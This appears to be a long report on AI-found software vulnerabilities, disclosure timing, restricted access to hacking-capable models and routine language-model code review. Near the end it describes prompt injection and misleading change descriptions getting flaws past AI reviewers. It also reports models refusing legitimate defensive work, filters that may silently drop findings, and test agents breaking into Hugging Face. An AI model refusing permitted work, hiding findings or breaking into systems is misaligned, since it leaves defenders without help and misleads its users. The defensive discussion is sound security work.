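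The essay also cites a Google statistic that the average time between a fix and the first attack is now minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19. This figure is easy to misread, because the average can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. A negative average must include zero-days, but a few that were exploited long before their fixes can outweigh all the other flaws. For example, if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth flaw 97 days before it, the average would be minus seven days.

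Individual cases are better evidence about the patch gap. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, nine hours after the public notice, although nobody had published a proof of concept. They first tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after the notice.

### Ten weeks of secrecy at PHP

The two PHP flaws that led to hundreds of supposed exploits in October show the uses and limits of secrecy. Both were in parts of the language that nearly every request to a website uses, and under the right conditions they let a stranger run code on the server.

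The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had seen the first signs of one of the vulnerabilities in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then. Every fix the security team considered would have broken existing programs, created a new way to crash servers, or forced changes on many other developers. The team couldn't agree on which to accept, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

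On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI reported that cause the same day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported it on August 24 after using models from Google and OpenAI. Three groups had found the same problem within two weeks, and an attacker could have found it too. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

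PHP's developers planned to release the fix on October 22, but the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online on October 20, without technical details. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation accuses the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo (the agreed period of secrecy). The developers announced that a fix was coming and moved its release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation says they helped other people build their own proofs of concept. By the time users could install the fix, exploits had been circulating since the previous night.

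At least one outsider probably knew about the flaws during the embargo, but the embargo was still worth having because far more people had exploits within a day after it collapsed.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Many projects will keep a reported flaw secret for up to 90 days, a limit that discourages developers from putting off the fix. The OCaml security team normally uses 90 days but is willing to publish sooner if a fix is ready. Greg Dahlman pointed out, in the same discussion as Bagnall's Samba figures, that the private mailing lists where Linux distributors prepare their updates allow only 14 days of secrecy.

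Several maintainers in that discussion doubted that these periods still make sense. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Willy Tarreau of the Linux kernel was already doing this increasingly often. Alan Coopersmith added that maintainers of the internet's main name servers seemed to be moving toward the same practice. Another reason was that private reports take more work than public ones, because fewer people can help, and the number of reports has risen sharply. The maintainer of the file-copying program rclone, quoted by Willison, said it received about 20 reports in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month this summer.

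*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) makes the fullest case that these reports no longer deserve special treatment. Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go. He taught new members that they owed a prompt answer to anyone who reported a vulnerability, because the reporter was giving them a rare insight and keeping it confidential. He now thinks the insight and the confidentiality are worth little, because maintainers and attackers can both run a model to find vulnerabilities themselves. The hard part is working out which of the model's findings are real, and attackers have to do that too.

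Valsorda agrees that extremely severe flaws and reports from trusted researchers deserve special treatment, and doesn't call for publishing everything immediately. William Woodruff, who handles well over a dozen reports a week, goes further. In a reply quoted in the essay, he says he now leans "much more heavily away" from coordinated disclosure. Thomas Ptacek, who comments online as tptacek, defends immediate publication on principle: "Better that people know, than that information be concealed from them". People who know about a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature or take a machine offline while they wait for a fix.

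Often, though, defenders can only wait for a fix. Two days after the October release, somebody made another PHP flaw public (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The flaw, which let attackers run code on other people's servers, was public for almost four weeks before the fix came out on November 19.

Bagnall argues that because models can build exploits from a patch or an announcement, suppliers have more reason to release their fixes at the same time, even if they have less reason to keep the flaw secret beforehand. If five suppliers ship the same library and one publishes its fix a week early, customers of the other four are exposed for that week. Organisations that update slowly, such as hospitals that must test each change, are exposed for longer, and some devices will never receive the fix.

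The delay before a flaw is disclosed should therefore depend on how long a sound repair takes and how much harm the flaw could do. A 14-day limit would have forced PHP's developers to reveal a flaw that exposed a large part of the web eight weeks before they could fix it. Keeping a minor flaw secret for 90 days mainly creates work when three people have reported it in a week. The curl team has a sensible new policy, under which people report minor flaws publicly and severe ones privately.

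One objection to changing the rules at all is that the present situation may be temporary. In another reply to Valsorda, Avery Pennarun expects that developers will eventually release fewer vulnerabilities, which would again make them hard to find and private reports valuable. Valsorda thinks the present situation will last at least as long as models keep improving.

### Faster updates and what they cost

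If attackers need less time to study a fix, users have to install it sooner. Suppose 100 clinics use the same booking software and install the fix at a steady rate until all of them have it after *T* days, while attackers have an exploit after *t* days. At that point, a share (*T* − *t*) / *T* of the clinics is still unprotected, and these clinics stay exposed for another (*T* − *t*) / 2 days on average. The average exposure across all 100 clinics is therefore (*T* − *t*)² / (2*T*) days.

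| Exploit ready after | Average exposure if updating takes 30 days | Average exposure if updating takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 days | None |
| 1 day | 14.0 days | 2.6 days |

With a 30-day schedule, the faster exploit more than triples the exposure. But clinics that switch to a seven-day schedule end up safer than they were before, even with the faster exploit.

Mozilla now releases Firefox updates more often. It moved the small "dot" releases from roughly monthly to roughly weekly, and since September it has published a new main version every two weeks instead of every month. *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (Sneddon, 2026) describes the change to main versions, which was announced in July. TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026) reports that Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru called the new schedule an "experiment" for now. Braun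 and Kerschbaumer say that Mozilla also keeps its discussion of each security bug private until most users have updated. That withholds useful details, but the study's models didn't have them either.

Even with weekly releases, a fix is public for days before it reaches users, and Mythos needed an hour. Firefox can at least update itself, but the programs that use cohttp are run by other people, so Madhavapeddy can't update them. Each of those people has to notice the new version and install it.

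Releasing a fix sooner leaves less time to test it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. A rushed fix may also fail to remove the flaw, though haste may not be the cause of every incomplete fix. PHP's developers had to repair one of their October fixes again in November because it was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), even though they had worked on it for ten weeks and brought the release forward by only a day.

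An update can also be malicious, because attackers sometimes take over a developer's account and publish a poisoned version of a popular library. Willison thinks the best defence is to wait a few days before installing any new release, in the hope that someone else spots the problem first. The N-day study recommends the opposite, installing updates without delay.

A team can follow both pieces of advice by delaying ordinary updates and installing security fixes everywhere as soon as they have run for a few hours on a handful of machines. It has to check that a release really is a security fix, since an attacker could label a malicious release as one. It also has to know what software it runs. InfoQ reports that many operators spent the day of the PHP release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

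## Does restricting the strongest models help defenders?

Restricting a model helps the defenders who get access to it, but mainly until attackers can download a similar model. For Mythos Preview, that took a little over four months. Its first users could find and fix many flaws in that time, but most defenders were still waiting for access when attackers could download a similar model.

### Project Glasswing

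When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it limited access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic argued that models this good at hacking would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". It wanted the people responsible for the most important software to look for its vulnerabilities first. In May, Anthropic added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

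On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it announced Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model that anyone could use but that blocked most security work. The US government then issued an export control directive against Fable 5 and the unrestricted version, Mythos 5. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all Glasswing partners on June 12. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations.

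In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Claude Mythos 5 scan their own code without giving them direct access to the model. Customers receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users give the model instructions.

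### How long was the head start?

Defenders' head start lasts from the day they get a model until attackers get a comparable one. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out in mid-August.

| Date in 2026 | Who could start using a Mythos model for security | Compared with GLM-5.3's release |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 partners | About 19 weeks earlier |
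| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements | Up to 11 weeks earlier |
| August 21 | Business customers, for scans of their own code | About a week later |
| October 6 | Other security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks | About 7 weeks later |

The comparison with GLM-5.3 was about exploits, so the head start in finding flaws may have lasted longer. But it was probably still shorter than Anthropic had planned for. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months. The first open-weight model to come close on exploits did so in under three months.

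Some organisations used the time well. Mozilla shipped fixes for 271 bugs in April alone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's figure comes from a survey of only some partners and counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

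A weaker model helped defenders fix many vulnerabilities where repairs were easier to make. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its code-scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Around the same time, Anthropic knew of only 97 fixes for the vulnerabilities it had found in open-source software. It attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. For many defenders, then, a shortage of people to make repairs was a bigger obstacle than lack of access to Mythos.

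Restriction may also slow the progress of open-weight models. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and a US official has accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was good at programming but poor at exploits, since Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced attack techniques out of Fable's answers. The accusation is unproven, and any delay from the filters was short, because GLM-5.3 was much better at exploits only a month later.

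Each stronger closed model gives defenders with access a new head start. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers helps much less now that they can download GLM-5.3, but Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are considerably better. If open-weight models stay four months behind, a defender who gets each new model immediately stays about four months ahead, while one who waits four months for approval has no head start.

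### What verified defenders can get now

Anthropic and OpenAI now loosen their safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and the original Glasswing partners are moving to the highest level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to intrusions | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
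| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants need a paid account and either photo identification or a business registration. They must describe their work and protect their accounts, and Anthropic normally keeps their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level. It says people who only want to review their own code or fix known flaws can use its ordinary models.

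On 50 tasks from a security benchmark, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for an ordinary customer, 46 for a customer with Defense Access, and none for a customer with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access. Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and Red adds models trained for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's results for a set of sensitive requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to selected Red customers.

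Low scores at the lower levels are partly intended, because OpenAI's test consists of the requests an attacker would most like to make. The scores don't measure how well a model finds or repairs flaws. But defenders sometimes need an exploit too, for example to convince a developer that a flaw is serious. An independent researcher can't get Anthropic's permission to build one, because only organisations can apply for Red Team Access.

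### Who still has trouble getting access?

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried in April to reach many verified defenders, while Anthropic gave access to a much smaller group. By June, the companies were helping to decide which defenders could use the best tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic said then that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access, but Glasswing had invited about 200.

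Volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access or sign up for free scans, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offer credits to defenders. The paperwork is harder for a small penetration-testing firm. If it lacks an industry accreditation or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It also needs separate approval to use the model for customers, and it can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model directly.

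Approval doesn't guarantee that access will last. OpenAI apologised to some Daybreak users after its own error forced them to verify themselves again, and warned that reapplying might not restore their access. The June suspension affected even the partners Anthropic had chosen for the importance of their software.

### When a model refuses to help

Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from frontier models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its request was blocked when it asked Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code.

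In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complains that Opus 4.8 blocked most of their prompts. Anthropic told the developer to apply for verification through Cursor, which did not yet offer it. Such complaints show that the filters block some legitimate work, but not how often, since people rarely write posts about requests that went through.

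When a model openly refuses a request, the user at least knows to try another. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, worry more about "hidden guardrails", which make a model do worse at security work without the user being told. Their example is Claude Opus 4.8, which scored low in a test of eight models by their employer, Hacktron, below even an older, cheaper Claude model. Hacktron sells security testing and is also searching OpenAI's systems for flaws.

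They suspect that safeguards interfered, but say that the model may instead have wrongly dismissed real findings. One small test can't distinguish these explanations. Someone would have to run the same model on the same code with and without its safeguards, which only the developer and approved users can do.

The complaint matters even if Hacktron's example has another cause. Suppose a model detects the missing length check in the clinic's booking server, but a filter makes it leave this out of its report. The clinic would see no flaws in the report and might stop looking for them. Model developers could prevent this by always telling users when a safeguard has changed or shortened an answer.

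Refusals can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that the responders had been "unable to use frontier models during their incident". Goller thinks Daybreak Blue, which removes some of OpenAI's filters, closes this gap, which implies that safeguards had kept the responders from using those models.

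Both accounts are second-hand and leave out exactly which requests failed and whether a frontier model would have ended the attack sooner. But the explanation is plausible, because someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the intruder's commands and exploits, and a filter could easily misclassify these as a request to attack.

Blue and Defense Access now both cover this kind of work, but a two-day wait is a long time when an intruder is already inside. A security team should therefore apply before it needs help. It should also keep an open-weight model ready in case the closed one refuses or becomes unavailable.

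### Should developers hold back open-weight models?

The same freedom that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. In their July tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. It failed at many of these tasks because it lacked the skill. Stronger refusals would make misuse harder on Moonshot's own service, but they would protect much less against people who have the parameters, because those people can retrain the model and run it without Moonshot's filters.

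Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is harder to undo, since a user would have to teach the model the missing material. But the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, so the approach seems to delay attackers only a little at best. It may also hurt defenders, who need a model that can recognise an attack.

A developer could instead delay publishing the parameters. The main argument for waiting is that a release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to AISI, quoted by The Decoder. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to release the parameters by July 27. The two institutes published their results on July 23, four days before that date. A longer gap would allow more thorough testing, and defenders could search their code with the hosted model before attackers could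 run it unobserved.

Delaying a model's release helps defenders only if the other leading developers also wait. If one company held back its model and a rival released an equally good one, defenders would lose a tool without gaining time. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American or British rules alone would not be enough.

Defenders also have good reasons to want models that nobody else controls. One is confidentiality, since using a Mythos model normally means letting Anthropic keep the data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let more customers store the data themselves. The June directive gives organisations outside the United States another reason, since a foreign government can cut them off from a closed model overnight.

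A permanent ban on strong open-weight models would leave these defenders dependent on a few companies. Delaying the release of such models by several months would harm them much less, because they could keep using the models they had already downloaded. A delay makes most sense for a model far better at hacking than anything already public. Even then, it would mostly help organisations that can fix flaws within those months, and many volunteer projects can't.

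## How can a team make language-model review of its own code routine?

Even a team without the strongest models can find many of its own flaws before attackers do, if it searches regularly and has someone to deal with the results. ISRG recommends auditing all existing code, reviewing every change before it goes into the program, and searching for similar flaws whenever a developer fixes one. Later models find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the audit is worth repeating.

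### The routine

ISRG doesn't say who should check the results or what should stop a release. One workable arrangement is:

| Step | Who checks the findings | What a finding should include | What should stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the existing code | A developer who knows that part of the program | The place, the cause, the possible harm and, if possible, a test that shows the flaw | A confirmed serious flaw |
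| Review each change before merging it (adding it to the main version) | The change's author and a colleague | The same, plus how the change causes the flaw | A confirmed serious flaw, or a serious warning nobody has answered |
| Search for similar flaws after writing a fix | Whoever reviewed the fix | A list of the places searched, and a test for each new flaw | Another way to exploit the same mistake |
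| Repeat the audit when models improve | As in the first audit | As in the first audit | A confirmed serious flaw |

The audit should start with code that strangers can reach, such as the clinic's login page and booking form. OpenAnt saved most of its costs by filtering code this way. A team can begin with the free tool in GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*. The tool takes an hour or two to audit a medium-sized codebase. GitHub recommends running it several times, because a second run can give very different results.

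Software Mansion's *Vulnerability Research*, a guide for developers, recommends asking the model to report every finding with its severity, file and lines, type of vulnerability, explanation and suggested fix. A developer should then verify each finding by hand. The explanation needs checking too, because a model can correctly judge a change unsafe but point to the wrong flaw. A developer who trusted the verdict alone might repair harmless code and leave the real flaw in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores the verdict, the diagnosis and the evidence separately.

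Once the audit is done, reviewing each change helps keep new flaws out. ISRG suggests running this review automatically alongside the program's other tests, with a service such as GitHub Copilot, Google Gemini or Claude Code Review.

When a developer fixes a vulnerability, ISRG wants the team to search for variants before releasing the fix, because attackers will search for them once it is out. The team should look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and for other routes to the same flaw. Model-written fixes often left such routes open in the test by Mierczuk and colleagues. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, it is usually better to release a sound fix at once and continue the search afterwards.

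A new model is a good reason to repeat the audit, as GPT-6 Cyber showed by finding 81 new flaws in Firefox. A new model may matter less for everyday review. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found that GPT-6 Astra caught only about 4% more known bugs and cost more (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra in code review*). A small team could therefore review every change with a cheap model and save the expensive one for occasional audits.

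### One missing permission check, from submission to merge

Suppose three programmers maintain the clinic's booking software, and one of them, Ana, adds a page where patients can download their appointment letters. The page's address contains the letter's number, such as 1041. Ana's code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that letter 1041 belongs to them. A patient who changes the number to 1042 gets somebody else's letter.

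All the team's tests pass because in each one a patient downloads their own letter. Like most logic errors, this one doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding such errors with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

When Ana submits the change, a model reviews it. The existing page for test results checks that a record belongs to the logged-in patient, and the model flags that the new page doesn't. Its report identifies the lines, explains that any logged-in patient can read any letter, and rates the flaw as high severity. It also includes a test in which one patient requests another's letter.

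Ben, who wrote the software's permission code, runs the test on a private copy with invented patients. The test returns the wrong person's letter, so Ben confirms the finding and blocks the merge. If the report had been wrong, he would have recorded the reason and allowed the merge.

The model suggests refusing any request unless the letter belongs to the person who is logged in. This stops the attack, but Ben knows that parents use their own accounts to manage their children's appointments, and the fix would prevent them from opening their children's letters. Ana also allows registered guardians, and adds one test for a guardian and another for a stranger. The model then reviews the revision, because its first review didn't cover the new lines.

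Before releasing anything, the team has the model list every other page that takes a record number from the address. There are eleven, and one of them, which patients have used for a year to cancel appointments, also lacks the permission check. Ben confirms this flaw too. It is more urgent than Ana's, because anyone with an account can already exploit it. The team moves the permission check into one shared function, makes all twelve pages use it, and releases the fix with Ana's new page. Ben also searches the server's logs for signs that someone has cancelled other people's appointments.

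A real model could easily have missed Ana's mistake, since GLM-5.2 and Claude Code both scored below 40% on Semgrep's benchmark of this kind of flaw. So Ben should read every change to permissions even when the model finds nothing. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, gives similar advice in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026). Gill would send changes to authorisation rules, payments, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

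### What has automated review found in Linux?

The best-documented case of routine review is Sashiko, a free tool that examines proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Google engineers built it and gave it to the Linux Foundation. By November 2026 it was completing about 1,200 reviews a day, according to *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026).

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026), Gushchin, one of those engineers, describes testing Sashiko on 1,000 recent changes that had introduced bugs. In March, it found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% two months earlier. Gushchin attributes the improvement to better models, instructions and review steps. In November, with the newer Gemini 4 Carbon model, Sashiko found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 past bugs.

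Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so Sashiko clearly adds something to human review. The test can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because it included only bugs that people had missed, and people would score zero however good they were. Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the tool's documentation, still describes the March result as "in some sense" already above the human level. A fair comparison would give people and Sashiko the same new changes and count the bugs each found. Some of the later fixes may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

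Results from everyday use are encouraging too. Google tracked 21,500 changes that developers had merged, and counted how many needed a follow-up fix within 60 days:

| Group of changes | Needed a fix within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Clean Sashiko review | 0.9% |
| Merged despite a critical warning | 7.6% |

A critical warning is therefore worth taking seriously, although the tool didn't necessarily cause the difference. Simple changes are more likely to get a clean review and less likely to contain bugs. Some developers may have merged a change first and then fixed what the warning described, which would raise the 7.6%. Both figures understate how many changes were faulty, because kernel bugs can go unnoticed for years.

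Fixes to recent changes have also become rarer overall. Over the 18 kernel releases before Sashiko, an average of 3.4% of changes needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. The share fell to 2.8% in Linux 7.1 and 2.2% in Linux 7.2. Linux accepts more than 85,000 changes a year, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points would mean about 1,000 fewer faulty ones. Google says it can't attribute the whole decline to Sashiko.

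False positives are harder to measure. According to Sashiko's documentation, their rate is "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and most are debatable rather than plainly wrong. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that even Sashiko's unnecessary warnings usually have a reason behind them. But other kernel developers complain about too many wrong or misleading comments.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, said that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews identified a real bug. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, replied that this was the share of reviews, not comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, found 466 comments in 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of the reviews contained exactly one correct comment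 each, only about a quarter of all comments would be correct, though the share would be much higher if every comment in those reviews were correct.

### How well do other tools do, and what does a review cost?

General-purpose tools miss much more in GitHub's test. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes a benchmark of AI reviewers on representative code changes from GitHub. According to Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, the top entry in October found 26% of the confirmed problems, and 87.8% of its reports were right. In code with 100 such problems, it would make about 30 reports, 26 of them correct, and miss 74 problems. The top entry was GitHub's own Copilot, so GitHub had a commercial interest in the test, although such a low score does little to promote the product.

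The 26% isn't comparable with Sashiko's 75.8%. Sashiko has detailed instructions for one program, and its test used only bugs serious enough for somebody to fix later. Copilot has to work on all kinds of software and has changed since October. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) reports that GitHub now has several independent AI reviewers examine each change and combines their comments. With a budget of $3, mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%.

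Companies' tests of their own products deserve more suspicion. DeepSource, which sells code review itself, gives the example of Greptile in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. Greptile found 82% of the bugs in its own test, but 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, tested it on the same five projects. Greptile's test had only 50 cases, so chance could easily have moved its score by ten percentage points, but not by 37. The testers probably chose different cases or counted catches differently. A team can get a more relevant answer by running a tool on twenty or thirty of its own past changes that turned out to contain bugs.

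Running a review is fairly cheap. Reviewing one kernel patch used about 1.8 million input tokens, according to a screenshot caption in Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 per million, this would cost about $3.60. A team that merges 20 changes a week and spends $3 on each would pay about $3,100 a year. But if a developer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each review's comments, their time costs another $26,000 a year. Reducing false positives would therefore usually save more than finding a cheaper model.

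### What does it do to developers' work?

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that in a large project, review has always limited the speed of development more than writing code has. AI coding tools have made this worse. Cross (2026) reports in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* that a Harvard working paper found review time rose 49% at companies using AI coding agents, while the amount of code rose by up to 30%.

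Kerner reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 38% thought review had become slower since they adopted AI and 25% thought it had become faster. These results are about AI-written code rather than AI reviewers, but they show why a reviewer that adds many comments may be unwelcome. In the same survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged.

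Sashiko's comments can also give people work they didn't expect. In the 204 memory-management reviews, 72% of the comments were about the submitted change and 12% were about how it interacted with existing code. Another 9% described older bugs that the author hadn't introduced. The 19% of reviews that included such bugs gave the author about 19 extra lines to read on average. In a few reviews, older bugs took up more than three quarters of the text.

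Those bugs may be worth fixing, but whoever edited nearby code may not be the right person to fix them. A team could send these findings to the same queue as its audit results and ask the author to answer only comments about the change. The study found almost no repeated comments across reviews, so old bugs shouldn't fill the queue with duplicates.

### Claude Security and the advantage of owning the code

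Businesses fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. They were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

A team that owns the code doesn't have to write a detailed report for an outside maintainer and wait for a volunteer to find time for it. In a company, the developer who receives the finding may have written the faulty code, and can ask a colleague what it was meant to do. Their employer pays for the work and decides when to release the fix.

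The figure is a count of fixes and doesn't include the number of findings, their severity or the number of customers. Companies may have fixed the easiest findings first, and some fixes may be incomplete.

### What can go wrong?

Developers may ignore the warnings, especially if many are wrong. *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes Morton's proposal to require developers to respond to Sashiko's comments on their memory-management changes. Stoakes and others objected that this would burden people who were already overworked. Cloudflare has gone further than Morton proposed by letting its own AI reviewer block a merge when it finds a serious problem. A small team could require an answer only to serious warnings, accept a one-line reason for rejecting one, and look at the rejected warnings every few months. This check would show whether the tool needs better instructions because most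 of the rejected warnings were false alarms, or whether the team is rejecting warnings too quickly because some later proved right.

A report that finds no bugs can be more dangerous than a false warning, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. Foma's note mentions a team lead at Linear, a software company, who no longer reads changes line by line because AI agents do most of the searching for bugs. The lead has more time to ask whether a change solves the right problem, but relies on tools that may miss most of the bugs.

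Linux developers have argued about whether Sashiko may add a "Reviewed-by" tag, which normally records a reviewer's opinion that a change has no serious problems left. *Stop false review statements* objects that a tool can't hold an opinion. So a clean report shouldn't count as a colleague's approval. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst quoted by Kerner, recommends combining independent AI review with automated tests, security scanning and human review, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. Teams should also track how many bugs reach their users, which only 22% of respondents in the survey said they did.

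Another common weakness is using the same AI agent to write and review code. In the survey, 47% said their organisations did this. If a model writes a page without restricting patients to their own letters, it may miss that flaw when it reviews the page. Nashawaty advises against using the agent that wrote the code as the final check. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that Linux developers run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Different models can still make the same mistake, so high-risk changes also need human review.

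A malicious contributor could hide instructions to the reviewing model in a code change, which is known as prompt injection. A description of the change can also sway the model without any hidden instructions. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that misleading descriptions could get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers, and it argues that security judgements should rest on the code itself. A team can therefore first have a model judge the code without seeing the description.

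Defences against hidden instructions are incomplete. *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks on automated build systems, cites a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its own instructions. It also cites a review with the phrase "no one has a complete fix" in its title. The safest assumption is that someone will eventually fool the model, so it should have no passwords, no access to the live system and no power to merge a change. A person should also approve every contribution from a stranger.

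Using an outside service also means sharing code with it. Sashiko's documentation warns that the tool may send the model's provider related files and large parts of the project's history along with the change, and that users are responsible for making sure they have permission. In its "local review" mode, the tool runs on the user's machine, but the model may still run elsewhere. Before using a review service, a team should check how long the provider keeps its code, whether it trains models on it, and whether customers' contracts allow the transfer. Passwords and patient records shouldn't be in the code at all. If the code can't be shared outside the organization, a small open-weight model run locally can do some of the work, as SRLabs found with a laptop.

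### What can a team with little money get free?

Open-source projects have the most options. ISRG points them to Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers with security, and to Anthropic's programme for open-source developers. Projects with time to deal with the results can also sign up for free scans from Anthropic. ISRG also suggests asking around, because plenty of people have spare model credits and enjoy this work.

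Much of the software costs nothing, even for a private company, but running a model usually does:

| Tool | What is free | What may cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | The program, and Google's reviews of public Linux patches | Model use for anyone running their own copy |
| GitHub's audit tool | The program | A Copilot licence and model use |
| Alibaba's OpenCodeReview | The program | Model use |
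| Copilot, Gemini and similar services | A limited amount of use from some providers | Anything beyond that |

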